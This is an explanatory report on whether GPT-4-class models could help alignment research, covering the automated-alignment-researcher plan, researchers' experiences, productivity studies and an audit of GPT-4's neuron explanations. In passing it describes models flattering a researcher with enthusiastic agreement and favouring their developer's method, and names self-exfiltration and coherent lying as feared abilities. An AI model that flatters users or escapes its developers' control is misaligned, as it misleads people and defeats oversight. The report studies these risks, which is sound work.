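# Were GPT-4-class models useful for alignment research, and how capable must a research assistant be?

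## The plan to use AI for alignment research, and the two thresholds

Alignment research is research on making AI systems do what people intend, and on finding out whether they do. Since 2022, a leading plan in the field has been to hand much of that research to AI systems themselves. People could start trying this plan when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 in March 2023. Could the best models of the day already help? If not, how much better would a model have to be? And could a model that good already do serious harm?

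A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), which developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. After that training, the model can continue any text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers train it further. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and the training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that people had preferred the answers of a small model with this further training to those of a model without it that was about a hundred times larger.

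RLHF works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A 2023 TIME profile of Leike gave the example of a chief executive who asks GPT-4 how to raise profits. She can probably see whether the advice would bankrupt the company. A much later model might produce a plan too complex for her to judge, and she would have to follow or reject it anyway. A good part of alignment research concerns what to do when people can no longer judge a model's answers. One family of approaches is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone. Leike's usual example is computer code. A human reviewer misses many bugs, but if a second model points out a suspicious line, checking that line is far easier than searching the whole program.

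### What alignment researchers do

Most of an alignment researcher's week looks like ordinary machine-learning work. Researchers write code, train models on new examples, collect thousands of their answers and run evaluations, which are standard tests of behaviour. They read transcripts to see what the model did, because scores alone can be misleading, and they argue about what to try next. Some work on theory and run few experiments or none. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that his team spends only a very small fraction of its time on decisions of research taste, such as which experiment is worth running or which result is interesting. These decisions can still matter a great deal, because a team that picks the wrong question wastes the work that follows.

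In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Leike divided alignment research into two kinds of work. The first is engineering that anyone would do to make models more capable, such as implementing and running experiments and looking at the results. The second is specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight or what to do next after finishing a paper. He expected the industry to automate the engineering whatever his team did, and he saw the team's job as automating the rest.

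Two other distinctions matter more for judging whether a model can help. The first is between two kinds of research. In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated empirical work, which experiments can check, from conceptual work, which consists of definitions, arguments and theory that experiments can't check. An experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023 is empirical. Researchers trained a strong model on the error-ridden answers of a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising something smarter than themselves, and measured how much of its ability the strong model still showed. Carlsmith's list of conceptual work includes an early proposal, from 2018, to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The main way to evaluate such work is to think about it and argue, and he considers the human record at this, in philosophy or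 futurism for instance, fairly weak. The line between the two kinds has shifted as models improved, because researchers became able to run experiments on questions about deception and oversight that had been purely theoretical.

The other distinction concerns single tasks. Leike wrote about "crisp and fuzzy tasks" in a November 2024 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, adopts the terms. A crisp task is one where people can clearly check success, such as writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper's findings imply, has no clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about the result.

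Both empirical and conceptual research can include crisp and fuzzy tasks. A theoretical project may contain a mathematical proof, which is crisp, and empirical work requires a lot of judgement. In automated red teaming, for example, one AI system searches for situations that make another misbehave. The result seems crisp because the target either misbehaves or does not, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the work also involves choosing which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a particular transcript and how to present the findings. A high score on coding tests is therefore not enough to show that a model can do empirical alignment research.

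### From a 2022 proposal to Superalignment and Anthropic

In March 2022, a year before GPT-4, Leike proposed that the field aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment rather than a full solution. This would be an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning its more capable successors.

The plan is attractive because nobody has to solve the hardest problem directly. Leike told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and that perhaps no living human could work it out. Aligning the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, is a much easier problem. If people can do that, then an aligned system as good as those people should be able to align the model after, and so on. The plan works only if, at every step, somebody has good grounds for trusting the new model before relying on its research.

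Two further assumptions support the plan. Leike believes that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so people can recognise good work they could not have done themselves. He also expects AI labour to be much easier to expand than human labour, because a company can get more of it by buying more chips.

One risk of the plan is that a system able to do alignment research could probably do AI research in general, and so bring dangerous models closer. Leike told Filan that alignment would gain more from automation because its research community is much smaller. That follows if both communities receive the same amount of AI labour, since the smaller one then grows by a larger factor. But if automation makes every researcher ten times as productive, the ratio between the two communities' output stays the same.

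On 5 July 2023, OpenAI took up the plan. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's cofounder and chief scientist, with four years to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The team would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It intended to use scalable oversight to train the system on work that people struggle to judge, and to study how training on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they cannot. It would check the result by automating the search for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them.

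OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Leike told Wiblin that the total included everything OpenAI then had access to plus everything it had on order. He also said the 20% was for the problem as a whole, so other teams might use some of it. TIME described the pledge as 20% of the computing resources available to OpenAI, which would be a considerably bigger promise because the company was growing fast.

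The team of about 25 people lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded it. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. One of them said the team was never told whether the 20% meant a fifth every year or 5% a year for four years. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but their account fits Leike's public complaint of "struggling for compute". The episode is poor evidence about whether the plan could work, because the team had less than a quarter of its planned time and, if the sources are right, a small part of its promised computing power.

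Leike moved to Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. Fortune (2024) quoted him as saying he would "continue the superalignment mission" there, with a team whose work would include scalable oversight and automated alignment research. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that the automated alignment researcher was now in sight, but conceded that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. Bowkis and colleagues are much more worried, but still describe automation as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence.

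### GPT-4-class models and the three roles a model can play

In this report, a GPT-4-class model is a language model of roughly GPT-4's ability, released between March 2023 and early 2024. Examples include GPT-4 itself and Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023. The end date is a convention based on the release of Anthropic's Claude 3 family in March 2024. Quartz reported that Anthropic said these models outperformed GPT-4.

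People who say that such a model "helped alignment research" can mean different things. They may mean that researchers experimented on it, which requires no research ability from the model. GPT-4 was an excellent object of study because simple tricks of wording, known as jailbreaks, could get it to do things its developers had trained it to refuse, and nobody could fully explain why the training had failed to cover those cases. OpenAI's announcement listed the chance to study alignment problems in existing models among its reasons for optimism.

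A model can also be a tool for one task. In May 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write explanations of what each neuron in GPT-2, a smaller and older model, responds to. TIME called the results mixed, though GPT-4 identified one neuron that seemed to correspond to Canadian people and places. GPT-4 did work that a person would otherwise have had to do, at a scale no person could match, but people chose the question, designed the procedure and interpreted the output.

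An automated alignment researcher is an AI system that carries out alignment research with little human direction, including deciding what to try and interpreting the results. An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 came much closer to this. The company gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run code and a shared forum for their findings, and asked them to look for better ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. People still chose the problem and the measure of success.

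A single project can use models in several roles. In the automated audits that Leike's team uses, one model writes scenarios that tempt a second to misbehave, and a third grades the transcript. The second model is the object of study, and the other two are tools. Reports of "AI doing alignment research" are easier to understand if the reader asks what each model did and what people did.

### Two points on a line

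The usefulness threshold is the level of ability at which a model speeds up alignment research substantially. Helping somebody tidy a paragraph or fix a script is not enough. If a model handles tasks that took up a tenth of a researcher's working hours, and nobody needs to check the results, the researcher's output rises by about 11%. If those tasks took up half the hours, output doubles. Time spent checking reduces both gains, and for fuzzy tasks it may cancel most of the gain.

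The danger threshold is the level of ability at which a model could cause catastrophic harm if it were misaligned or misused. A model past this threshold may be well behaved and well guarded, and never hurt anyone. But its safety depends on that good behaviour or on the guards, because it is no longer too weak to cause catastrophic harm.

If models reach the usefulness threshold before the danger threshold, researchers can for a time get a great deal of help from models that could not do catastrophic harm even if they were misaligned. How long that period lasts depends on how far apart the thresholds are and how fast models improve. If models reach the danger threshold first, anyone who wants serious help must get it from a system that could already do catastrophic harm, and must decide to trust that system before its research has made trusting it any safer.

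Picturing capability as a line is useful for stating the disagreement, but it is wrong about real models. GPT-4 knew more facts and handled more languages than any person, yet it made arithmetic mistakes that someone with pencil and paper would not, so no single point on a line describes it. Each threshold also depends on several different skills. Helping with alignment research requires programming, reading results correctly and some judgement about what to do next. When Leike listed for Filan the abilities that would worry him, he named telling coherent lies and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's computers by breaking through the security or talking an engineer into helping. Misuse depends on other abilities, such as knowing how to make a biological weapon.

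The skills that make a model useful for alignment research overlap with those that make it dangerous. A model that writes good research code has part of what it needs to attack a computer system, and one that understands how misaligned models might deceive their overseers has some of what it would need to deceive them itself. How much the skills overlap is disputed. Filan suggested to Leike that an automated researcher would have to be creative, good at planning and expert on misalignment, and that this combination sounds dangerous in itself. Leike replied that a model could provide much of the value by doing small, well-defined tasks, without having any long-run goals, and that the order in which skills appear as models grow is an empirical question. He suggested measuring separately how good a given model is at something like self-exfiltration and how much it helps with the research.

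## What researchers reported after using the models in their own work

Jan Leike's team at OpenAI worked with GPT-4 before its release. Two weeks after OpenAI announced Superalignment, Leike told Wiblin that the team had fine-tuned GPT-4 on alignment data (trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and tried to get its help with their research. "It just wasn't that useful," he said. He thought the same might happen with GPT-5, in which case the team would turn to GPT-6.

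Leike did not say what the alignment data were, which tasks the team tried, how it judged the results or how many people took part, and he gave no numbers. His verdict could mean that the model wrote bad code, that it wrote good code but had no ideas, or that its ideas weren't worth the time it took to check them. Elsewhere in the interview, he said that GPT-4 did not really write complicated codebases and that his team's experiments took a lot of engineering on large ones. He was much more enthusiastic about the neuron project, where GPT-4 did one narrow task at great scale, so he was probably judging it as a general research assistant. His remark is brief but deserves some weight, because he was recruiting for a project to automate alignment research and a better result would have suited him.

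### A theorist's experience with Claude 2 and GPT-4

Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical and philosophical side of AI safety, described his experience with the models in *LLMs for Alignment Research* (2024). Most of it was with versions of Claude before Claude 3. He found the models useful for programming. They might write junk, but he could keep pointing out the problems until the code worked, and with an unfamiliar language or library this could be quicker than writing it himself. He wrote "I just get garbage" about his attempts to discuss technical safety work with them. He found GPT-4 worse than Claude 2 for his purposes.

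He wanted new ideas or criticism, but by default both models enthusiastically agreed with whatever he said and summarised his points back to him. When Claude attempted structured reasoning, the result was usually wrong and "based more on vibes than logic". When he asked for papers on a very niche topic, the models usually made them up, and he often couldn't tell until he had searched for them. Claude also kept suggesting Constitutional AI as the solution to whatever alignment problem they were discussing. This is a training method from Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A bias towards its developer's methods makes an assistant a poor adviser on which methods to pursue.

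Demski thought programming was a reasonable comparison because both kinds of work turn an informal description into a formal one, either a program or a set of axioms. He asked several people why the models were so much better at programming.

Some attributed the models' weakness to training data, since there is far less text on mathematical philosophy than code. Demski was not sure. A reader of the essay agreed with the explanation and mentioned a chatbot that looks up AI safety articles before it answers, but someone familiar with the chatbot expected it to be useful at first mainly for finding existing knowledge. Leike's team gave GPT-4 extra alignment data and still did not get a good assistant. This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much data the team used or how good it was. Claude's tendency to favor Constitutional AI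 is also evidence against the data explanation. The model had clearly learned what the method was and that it had to do with alignment, but it still argued for the method badly.

Others said that mathematical philosophy is harder than programming, and Demski agreed that this was part of the answer. Programming also gives more feedback. A failed program often produces an error message that the user can paste back to the model, but a person has to notice when axioms don't capture the intended idea. This fits Demski's account of coding, in which the model produced junk at first and working code after a few rounds of correction. He suggested connecting language models to software that checks proofs. That would supply some of the missing feedback, although the software cannot check whether the axioms express what the researcher meant.

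Demski suggests in a footnote that he may have found the models more useful for programming than for safety research because language models help beginners more than experts, and he may be a worse programmer than safety researcher. If so, expert programmers should also have found the models disappointing, and newcomers to alignment theory should have found them helpful. But expertise cannot explain everything he saw, because invented references and invalid arguments are no more useful to beginners, who are only less likely to notice them.

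One blunter answer Demski heard was that if a model could do this kind of work, "we would all be dead". On that view, any model capable enough to be useful for theoretical work is also capable enough to be dangerous. Demski replied that people with a similar mindset would have said the same about programming a few years earlier.

Demski ran no systematic experiments, and his early conversations with Claude 3 seemed somewhat better. His complaint also applies to only part of the field because, as one reader pointed out, many people who work on safety spend much of their time on fairly ordinary machine learning and mathematics. Demski's remedy was to build models as collaborators rather than autonomous researchers.

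### Picking the winners of the Alignment Awards

A model might recognise good alignment theory even if it cannot produce it. One researcher tested this with GPT-4 on entries to the Alignment Awards, which had two contests. One received 52 entries on goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. The other received 63 on the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable system that does not resist being switched off.

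Three junior researchers had scored all the entries, and three senior ones had awarded prizes among the best fifteen. The researcher gave GPT-4 less to read than the judges had, only the 500-word summaries, because full entries could run to more than ten pages, too much for it to process at once.

At first GPT-4 labelled each summary on its own. The researcher tried prompts on the goal misgeneralisation contest and held back the shutdown contest as a test. With the best prompt, which GPT-4 had written after several rounds of feedback, it identified the goal misgeneralisation winner in seven of ten runs. It never identified the shutdown winner with the same prompt. The researcher also ran a knockout tournament, in which GPT-4 compared two summaries at a time and the one it chose advanced. The winning shutdown entry came first in five of ten runs and reached the semi-finals in three more. The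 goal misgeneralisation winner never came first.

Five wins in ten is far better than chance, since picking at random would find the winner about once in 63 runs. To survive six rounds half the time, an entry has to win roughly 89% of its matches. One judge's explanation for the difference between the contests was that, as the judge remembered it, the shutdown winner was "head-and-shoulders better" than any other submission in either contest, while the goal misgeneralisation contest had no such clear winner. That agrees with the researcher's early spot checks, in which GPT-4 could tell good entries from bad ones only when the difference was egregious.

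Two contests, several prompts and two methods that each worked once are weak evidence, and the researcher's own conclusion was "maybe". GPT-4 may also have been responding to good writing. When shown the first 330 words of a prize-winning science fiction story, it predicted that the author would make an amazing AI safety researcher. GPT-4 could not choose between good proposals. A funder might have used it to help weed out irrelevant applications, though even then it commonly rejected one or two entries that the human judges had given some credit.

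### What Leike's team had handed to Claude by January 2026

Two and a half years after his verdict on GPT-4, Leike gave a much more favorable one on the models at Anthropic, this time listing specific tasks. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that people on his team wrote most of their research code by hand at the beginning of 2025. A year later, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting the model edit files and run programs, was writing almost all of it. Claude could carry out standard workflows mostly by itself, such as collecting a model's answers, running evaluations and fine-tuning on worked examples. It also conducted the automated audits and did most of the transcript reading.

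These tasks take up most of an alignment researcher's week. The list is better evidence than the 2023 remark because it names particular tasks and colleagues could contradict it. However, Leike gave no error rates, which matter a lot for some of the tasks. Code that crashes is easy to notice, but if Claude reads a thousand transcripts and misses the strange one, researchers may never find out.

Claude models had also passed the alignment team's research brainstorming interview, starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The interview tests research ideas, for which Demski had found the earlier models useless. But it is short, and people who do well on it usually have other abilities that the interviewers don't need to test, such as noticing after two months that a project is going nowhere. A model that passes may lack those abilities. Leike himself still thought that a lack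 of research taste might delay automation.

In an informal poll reported in a footnote, alignment managers said around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, that they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. A manager who would give up at most a fraction *f* of the team expects the smaller team with the tools to produce as much as the full team without them. If the tools multiply each person's output by *u*, then (1 − *f*) × *u* = 1, so *u* = 1/(1 − *f*). Giving up 10% therefore implies a gain of 11% in output per person, and giving up 25% implies 33%.

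The calculation assumes that a team's output is proportional to its size. If managers could let the least productive people go, or if computing power limits the team more than labour does, the same answers imply a smaller gain. So these managers put a fairly modest value on the tools while Claude was taking over nearly all of the coding, which makes sense if much of the coding wasn't holding the research up.

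### The surveys of Anthropic's staff

Other people at Anthropic gave much higher figures at about the same time. The system card for Opus 4.5, a document describing the company's tests of the model, has a section on an internal survey of how staff used it. According to Hjalmar Wijk's summary, in a thread that the forum user wunan reposted, heavy users reported a median productivity gain of 2x and a mean of over 3x. Wijk suspected that the numbers were inflated.

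The surveys for Opus 4.5 and its successor Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic still used a survey of this kind in its February 2026 risk report, as part of its case about the risks from automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that case and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the granularity of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

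Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack about Claude Mythos, a stronger model, and reported a productivity gain of about 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) disputes the figure. Its author thinks reasonably informed employees who had considered the matter in some detail would put the speed-up of their labour closer to 1.5x. The 1.5x figure is also an estimate of what people believe, and the author recommends improving such surveys rather than abandoning them.

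In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, described the model as "well below" the company's human researchers and engineers in capability. It also reported that the model's effect on the pace of internal research was in line with existing trends. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2, released in November, based partly on a questionnaire that Anthropic answered and an interview with a researcher. METR judged the new model a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

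All these figures are for AI research and engineering in general. In an earlier survey, from 2025, Anthropic asked 132 engineers and researchers across the company how they used Claude, and it reported on alignment staff separately. The Alignment and Safety teams, for instance, used Claude to build data visualizations.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Such answers may be unreliable. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, compared people's impressions with measured times. In the study, 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks on mature projects they had known for an average of five years. The study randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer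 with AI.

The programmers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, one of which was the first model to pass Anthropic's research brainstorming interview. The result also fits Demski's suggestion that experts gain less than beginners, since people who know a large project thoroughly are about the hardest people for a coding assistant to help.

The trial was small and none of the work was alignment research, but it affects how much to trust the reports about GPT-4. If people tend to overrate the help they get from AI, Leike's and Demski's disappointment is more believable than an equally casual report of great success would be. People can also underrate a tool by giving up before they have learned to use it. Demski was aware of this and named better prompts and fine-tuning among the obvious things to try.

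METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the experiment's data were an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out AI having no effect.

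Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One told METR that he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without (METR, 2026). Another completed none of the tasks he was randomly assigned to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI saves the most time, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

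The first trial had some of this problem too. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also expected the result to be out of date within months. For the second experiment, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up at 6%, and at about 20% under assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour high figures. Even the higher estimate is far below the doubling that Anthropic's heavy users reported, although it cannot account for people who refused to take part.

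Part of the gap may come from what people think they are estimating. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median answer for speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, was 3x. The medians for value, meaning how much more their work was worth, ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value when AI makes it quick to do things that were not worth doing before. METR's example is a researcher who quickly builds an interactive data dashboard that would once have taken far longer but matters little to the project. The visual displays that Anthropic's alignment staff build with Claude could easily fall into this category, though some will have helped people notice things they would otherwise have missed.

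METR doubts even the value figures. Its own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may well lean towards those with strong opinions about AI. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers rather than individual workers. Leike's poll was informal, but it asked the right people something close to the right question, and it produced a much lower figure than the survey of heavy users.

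Other evidence depends less on impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this increase and found under all of them that each researcher's effective output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

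METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research from inside, using performance data, staff surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the investigators estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. That estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4x when they included other companies' models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. Faster improvement in models is also not the same as faster alignment research, which may depend more on fuzzy tasks.

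Fixing the task in advance avoids the selection that spoiled METR's second experiment. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, a job that could come up in any alignment team. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Everyone had AI help, so the figure is the gain from a newer model over an older one, on a task where success is measured by how fast the script runs.

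## Tests of GPT-4 on single alignment tasks

OpenAI had measured GPT-4 on two fixed tasks much earlier. In a project published in May 2023, GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons inside another model. In one published in June 2024, a version of GPT-4 pointed out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Both projects reported numbers and comparison groups, which Leike's verdict of July 2023 did not, though their results are dated now that much stronger models have replaced GPT-4.

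### How GPT-4 explained neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer includes neurons, small units that each combine numbers from earlier in the network into a single number, called an activation. Researchers say a neuron fires on a token when its activation is high. A neuron that fires on "Monday" and "Friday" but on little else may be detecting days of the week.

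Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal numbers. This matters for alignment because those numbers might reveal deception that the model's answers don't. Before 2023, researchers mostly inspected neurons by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of them.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to inspect the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with the activation printed beside each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short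 explanation such as "days of the week".

To find out whether an explanation was any good, they gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with excerpts it had not seen. The simulator had no access to the neuron. It had to predict the activation on each token from the explanation alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted activations *s* and the real ones *a*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²]

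Here *ā* and *s̄* are the averages, and the sums run over all tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose GPT-4 explains a neuron as responding to days of the week, but the neuron really fires on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday". With invented numbers, one sentence might give:

| Token | We | play | every | Wednesday | and | rest | on | Thursday |
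|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Real | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2.5 and 1.25. The numerator is 75 and the denominator is about 114.6, so the score is 0.65. If the sentence had ended in "after lunch", the predictions would have matched perfectly and the same wrong explanation would have scored 1.

A stricter test is to replace GPT-2's real activations with the predicted ones and see how much its output changes. An explanation scores 1 if GPT-2 behaves as it did before, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activation. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), calls this the gold standard. Because the test was expensive, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found tracked the stricter measure reasonably well. They also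 confirmed that people tended to prefer the explanations that scored higher.

GPT-4 explained all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. Lee and colleagues found that the original prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, which implies that GPT-4 read over 700 million tokens before any simulation. A person who spent ten minutes on each neuron would need about 25 working years.

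OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 neurons, or roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The average score in layer 10, which the team used for comparisons, was 0.147. When Lee and colleagues reran the method on neurons drawn at random from every layer, with a weaker model as the simulator, the average was 0.12. Contractors paid by OpenAI wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 failed to explain many interesting neurons, and most of those it explained well were not very interesting.

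OpenAI presented the project as part of its plan to automate alignment research, and expected explanations to improve as models did. Scores rose slowly as the explaining model became more capable, but fell steeply as the model under study got larger. Within GPT-2, they also fell in the later layers. This was a problem for the plan, because OpenAI eventually wanted to interpret its largest models.

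### An audit of the best explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the high-scoring neurons four months later. They counted about 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8 and drew 300 at random.

In their observational test, the researchers treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on everything the explanation describes and nothing else. GPT-3.5, a weaker OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that made the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. When they checked the resulting sentences by hand, over 95% were valid.

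The neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered half of the examples on which the neurons fired. One GPT-2 neuron, which GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" and "Philadelphia" in the test sentences but not on "Thursday". Another, supposedly for colour words, fired on "violet", "pink" and "bakery" but not on "magenta".

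These error rates make the explanations look somewhat worse than they are. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had claimed only that a high-scoring explanation accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. The explanations left half of the activations uncovered, and some of those will have been faint ones that OpenAI never said it could explain. But the low threshold does not account for neurons that failed to fire on text matching their explanations, such as a supposed days-of-the-week neuron that stayed at or below zero on "Thursday".

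Huang and colleagues found that such explanations could score above 0.8 because of the excerpts used for scoring. Each neuron was scored on ten excerpts, the five with its highest activations and five chosen at random. For example, GPT-4 might explain a neuron that fires only on "2000" as "year 2000 and 2001". The top five excerpts would reveal the mistake only if "2001" also happened to appear in one of them. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The explanation would therefore get a perfect score more than 99% of the time, even though it is wrong about half of what it covers.

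Among the 300 neurons, the score also didn't indicate which explanations were more accurate, since the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.1. All 300 had scored between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate with accuracy, but a researcher still could not have found the most reliable of these good explanations by picking the highest scores.

The second test was an intervention to check whether GPT-2 uses a given neuron, since a neuron may fire whenever a year appears even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to compute anything. Researchers can run GPT-2 on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activation, and then run GPT-2 on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded value swapped in. GPT-2 should then answer 2001 if it relies on that neuron for the year, and 2024 if it does not.

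Huang and colleagues made swaps of this kind for a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and places, which together cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. For each concept they swapped groups of neurons, starting with those whose explanations for that concept scored highest. On most tasks this changed GPT-2's answers no more than swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Swaps for numbers had a larger effect than random swaps, but it was still modest.

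This is what the researchers meant by "little to no causal efficacy". Swapping all the neurons in a layer did affect the answers, most clearly in the first layer, but GPT-4's explanations didn't help identify which neurons mattered. An engineer who wanted to change how GPT-2 handles places, and used the explanations to decide which neurons to edit, would have done about as well choosing at random.

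### GPT-4, the score or the neurons?

GPT-4's explanations were part of the problem, since the contractors wrote better ones. It is less clear that anyone could have got much better explanations from GPT-4. Lee and colleagues tried four simpler ways of presenting the activations. The best of them raised GPT-3.5's average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125, but it raised GPT-4's only from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise.

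GPT-4 did far better when Bills and colleagues had it explain directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, instead of single neurons. They adjusted each direction until GPT-4's explanation fitted it well, and the average score in layer 10 rose to 0.718. The comparison isn't fair, because they had selected the directions for being easy to explain. But the result suggested that GPT-4 could describe a simple pattern when there was one, and that most neurons had no simple pattern.

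Many researchers drew that conclusion. In October 2023, Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activations as a larger set of cleaner features.

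Nick Cammarata, who had the original idea for OpenAI's 2023 project to explain neurons with GPT-4, has since changed his mind about how interpretable neurons are. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, wrote in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he gives a preliminary estimate that roughly 90% in Qwen3-32B, a modern open model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

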